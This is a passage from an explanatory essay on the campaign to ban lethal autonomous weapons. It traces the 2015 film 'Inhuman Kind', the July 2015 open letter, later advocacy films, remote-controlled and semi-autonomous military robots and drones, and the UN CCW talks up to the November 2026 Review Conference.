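A person controlled the weapon in Dallas and at Dobropillya, and SWORDS couldn't fire without an operator. Electronics360's *Humanoid robot soldier brings Star Wars-style sci-fi to the battlefield* (2025) reports Foundation's assurance that humans will make the final decision to fire for any armed Phantom. In 2015 Gizmodo's reviewer hoped that if Atlas ever went into battle, a soldier with an Xbox controller would be guiding it. Ukraine's armed robots look nothing like Atlas, but soldiers control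 them in roughly that way. These robots are weapons, but they aren't the autonomous weapons that Williams wants to ban.

A robot can also have a good deal of autonomy without being able to attack anyone. In late August 2026, a Ukrainian brigade tested navigation software called AI KIT on ground robots during a combat mission, along a route that took 17 hours. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) explains that when a robot is off the road, the software looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles, and judges whether the robot can get through. It doesn't need to recognise a fallen tree, only to work out whether it blocks the way, and none of this involves deciding whether to shoot anyone.

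The manufacturer, Tencore, is now trying to keep its robots moving when they lose both GPS and contact with the operator. SWORDS also had trouble with its radio link, and the problem is more serious for an armed robot than for one carrying food. When the link fails, an armed robot can stop, keep driving without firing, or fire at whatever its software identifies as a target. The Pentagon's 2012 directive forbids the third option for semi-autonomous weapons. But an army that keeps losing robots to jamming has a reason to want robots that can fire without an operator, even if nobody set out to build an autonomous weapon.

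Aerial drones are further along. With some, the pilot picks a vehicle and software steers the drone through its final approach, even if jamming cuts the connection. A person still chooses the target, whereas a drone like Israel's Harpy finds its own. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have found and attacked retreating fighters in Libya on their own in 2020, but it didn't establish that software had picked the targets.

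*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that by November 2026 activists were saying that drones able to strike on their own had been used in a few conflict zones. It adds that such drones had not been widely deployed. The activists may be right about those cases, but outsiders would find them as hard to confirm as Scharre found the Harop attack in Nagorno-Karabakh.

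## What part did the film play in the campaign, and what became of the ban?

Motherboard released *Inhuman Kind* at a good time, the week of the expert meeting in Geneva. According to Stop Killer Robots (2015), as the Campaign now calls itself, 50 campaigners and representatives of 90 countries attended the meeting. Williams published her article against the word "inevitable" the day before the film's release. The day after the release, the Campaign held a lunchtime event titled "Fully autonomous weapons are not 'inevitable'".

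But the film doesn't seem to have played any part in the meeting. The programme in the UN disarmament office's *Réunion d'experts de 2015 sur les systèmes d'armes létales autonomes* (2015) lists five lunchtime events that week. The Campaign ran three of them, and none was a screening. There is no known record of the Campaign or any diplomat using the film afterwards. Williams's interview gave the Campaign some publicity, but any influence the film had on policy is undocumented.

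### Reception and reissue

The film got little press. Gizmodo's reviewer admitted that his site usually joked about the robot Atlas for being so clumsy, but he found the film "sobering". Laughing Squid described it in a paragraph without judging it. *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists Gizmodo's review in its bibliography, so the review did reach some specialists.

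The film did better with awards. The Webby Awards' page lists "2 Wins, Nominee" for it in the technology video category for 2016, without naming the wins. They were the Webby Award and the People's Voice Award, which is decided by popular vote, according to the New York Film Academy's *Photography Instructor Wins Webby & People's Voice Award* (2016). "Nominee" presumably refers to the nomination that led to them. There is no reliable figure for how many people watched the film, and the popular vote doesn't show how large its audience was.

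The instructor in the academy's headline is Connelly LaMar, who made the film with his team at Motherboard. He said they started by asking why Google was buying robotics companies that worked for the military. Then they met people who feared the end of humanity, and the project grew into "a study of existential risk and the singularity" (the point at which machines surpass human intelligence). This helps to explain why the film mixes the danger from weapons with the danger from superintelligence. LaMar didn't mention the ban.

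On 16 February 2020 Vice reissued the film as *The Killer Robot Takeover is Inevitable*. The synopsis changed only to credit VICE, rather than Motherboard, with the access to the robots. Williams, one of the two speakers named in the synopsis, had rejected the idea in the new title in Geneva and again in her 2015 essay for VICE. The company may have just wanted a title that would attract clicks, and "takeover" suits the film LaMar described.

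### The open letter of July 2015

Tegmark contributed more to the campaign through an open letter three months after the film than he did in the film itself. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the letter, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had helped to organise, on 28 July 2015 at the opening of an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires. The central claim of the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) was that autonomous weapons would be "feasible within years, not decades", in practice if not in law.

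The signatories gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for people matching a description, and excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a person chooses. Their argument therefore did not cover remote-controlled robots like the ones Motherboard had filmed. They warned that if any major military power pushed ahead, an arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Every significant power would then mass-produce the weapons, which would eventually reach the black market. This is compatible with Williams's rejection of inevitability, because the signatories were predicting what would happen if nobody stopped the first country.

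They also worried that a public backlash against such weapons would hurt the rest of their field. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" would presumably exempt systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles.

*Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that over 1,700 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics and more than 11,000 other people had signed the letter by the time of the announcement. By mid-January 2016 the number of researchers had reached 3,037. *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (Stop Killer Robots, 2015) lists Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff among the signatories. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky also signed.

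Popular Science's writer was unimpressed by the letter, which he called "breezy", and by Musk's and Hawking's signatures, since neither man worked in the field. But he was impressed that nearly every major figure in artificial intelligence and robotics had signed. The signatories included people who could have built the weapons, which made the letter's claim that such weapons were feasible hard to dismiss. The signatories' expertise was less relevant to whether a treaty would work.

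The signatories didn't define "meaningful human control" either. Article 36, a British group, had coined the phrase in 2013, and Heather Roff told Popular Science that "we all like the way it sounds, but what does it mean?" At the start of July the Future of Life Institute had approved a $104,000 grant for her and Article 36 to work on a definition. Her first step was to compile a database of weapons that already had some autonomy, starting with those of the five countries that traded the most arms.

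By Stop Killer Robots' count, the letter led to more than 1,800 media articles. Tegmark told Motherboard that the experts building the technology "don't want anything to do with this". He appeared in the film and then helped organise the letter, but that doesn't mean the film led to the letter. His institute had already published a letter on AI safety in January, before the film came out.

### Films made by campaigners

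Advocates later made films of their own. In *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film from November 2017, a technology executive presents tiny drones that carry explosives. A customer describes the enemy by age, sex, fitness, uniform and ethnicity, and the drones find and kill people who match. The executive says that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city, "the bad half". Two men later release a swarm from a van, and the drones kill students in a lecture hall. A newsreader suggests that the victims had shared a video exposing corruption.

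At the end, Russell tells viewers that the film combines technologies that already exist, and that there is still time to prevent such a future. He was referring only to the components. He estimated that year that a wartime crash programme would need up to two years to mass-produce the finished weapon. Still, the film makes the problem of proliferation much easier to grasp than the letter does, because the killers in the lecture hall aren't an army.

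Accounts of who made *Slaughterbots* differ. Xconomy's *Campaign Against Killer Robots Depicts Bleak Future as Nations Meet* credits the Campaign, while Big Think's *Attack of the Slaughterbots* credits Russell, and neither mentions who paid for it. Its makers timed it for the first meeting of the CCW's formal expert group, and Russell presented it there at an event the Campaign hosted. *Slaughterbots* also spread quickly online.

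*Immoral Code* (2022) is a 23-minute documentary directed by Matthew Harmer. Stop Killer Robots commissioned it from Nice and Serious, a London agency. The film shows members of the public, some with a friend or relative, working through increasingly hard moral questions on a computer screen. Experts appear between these scenes, including the lawyer Thompson Chengeta, who argues that machines can never understand the value of human life.

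A reviewer of *Immoral Code* for Short of the Week, a website that shows short films, was bored by the experts but thought the questioning was "simply ingenious" because viewers start answering too. He disclosed that a colleague at the site had helped to devise the film. The questioning is good at showing how much people's answers depend on their values, and why those values would be hard to program. It is weaker as a case against autonomous weapons, because soldiers also disagree about hard moral questions and have to answer them under fire. Human Rights Watch used the film's release to call for a treaty requiring meaningful human control.

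VICE produced *Inhuman Kind* itself, and the published descriptions don't mention a demand for a treaty. The film also featured supporters of the military's programmes, which neither of the other films appears to do. Viewers who distrust campaigners might have found it more credible for that reason. But the Campaign had no say over how VICE used the film, so it couldn't do anything about the title in 2020. Campaigners could choose the message of films they controlled and, in the case of *Slaughterbots*, present it to diplomats.

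### The talks after April 2015

The 2015 meeting ended the day after the film came out. Arms Control Today's *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes* (2015) reports wide agreement that controlling these weapons was important, but no consensus on how. In November the CCW's members agreed to meet again. The Campaign titled its response, which CNAS lists, "More Talks in 2016 but Little Ambition".

The talks became more formal in 2017, when more than 70 countries sent experts to the first meeting of the new Group of Governmental Experts. About two years later, Williams had largely given up on the group. She predicted that unless the CCW changed course dramatically, states would negotiate the treaty outside the UN (Williams, in *Part II Killer Robots a Third Revolution in Warfare*). She also cited a poll the Campaign had commissioned, in which 61 percent of respondents supported a ban.

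In 2023 the CCW's members told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The wording let states work on the content of an agreement while still disagreeing about whether it should be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote what diplomats called a rolling text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

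Support was wider still in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. By the end of October 2026, 163 states had backed a resolution there, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the Assembly can't require any state to give up a weapon, and voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than signing a treaty does. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office.

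The expert group finished its work in early September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report left out some of the group's progress, but thought it was enough to start negotiations. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, called the report heavily watered down. Both wanted the CCW's Review Conference in November to begin work on a treaty. Days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

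### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama brought a proposal to start negotiations to the conference. The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That would have been enough to win a vote among the CCW's 128 parties, but any one of them can block a decision.

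*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The plan early in the week was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, every important part of it was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark words they haven't agreed on. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

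States therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The change of verb may matter less than it seems, since states can draft a treaty whatever they call the process. Losing the reference to prohibitions while keeping the consensus requirement was more damaging, because Russia or the United States can now block a ban at the end of the process as well as at the beginning.

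Russia and the United States both opposed a commitment to binding rules, as did Israel, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), and both wanted more freedom to develop the weapons. Løvold blames them equally in his headline, but all the specific objections he describes from the last night came from Russia. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold also accuses the Americans of helping to weaken the text earlier in the week. It is hard to tell how far they would have gone without Russia, because they didn't have to block the final proposal themselves.

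Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, was also pleased. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that he told AFP the next two years should establish which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states can regulate. On his reading, prohibitions were still open for discussion even though the word had been struck from the text. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

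Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" with no clear path to a binding agreement. Tegmark said states had agreed that it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", while the weapons enabled atrocities (ABC News). He was counting from 2013, when the CCW's members agreed to hold their first expert meeting. In a separate statement, he blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement".

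The outcome goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument, because members have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. But Tegmark's objection is more serious. The agreement keeps the consensus rule, and the states that opposed binding rules in November have given no sign that they will accept them in 2028.

Løvold concluded that states which want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as Williams had predicted years earlier. Williams's landmine campaign succeeded that way in 1997, when governments negotiated a ban outside the CCW without waiting for every major military power. The 98 states could do the same for autonomous weapons, and Russia couldn't stop them. They would probably get a stronger treaty, but Russia, the United States and Israel would be unlikely to sign it. Williams had warned in her 2015 Geneva article that the CCW might limit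 itself to "the lowest common denominator", and eleven years later Løvold described what it produced in almost the same words.
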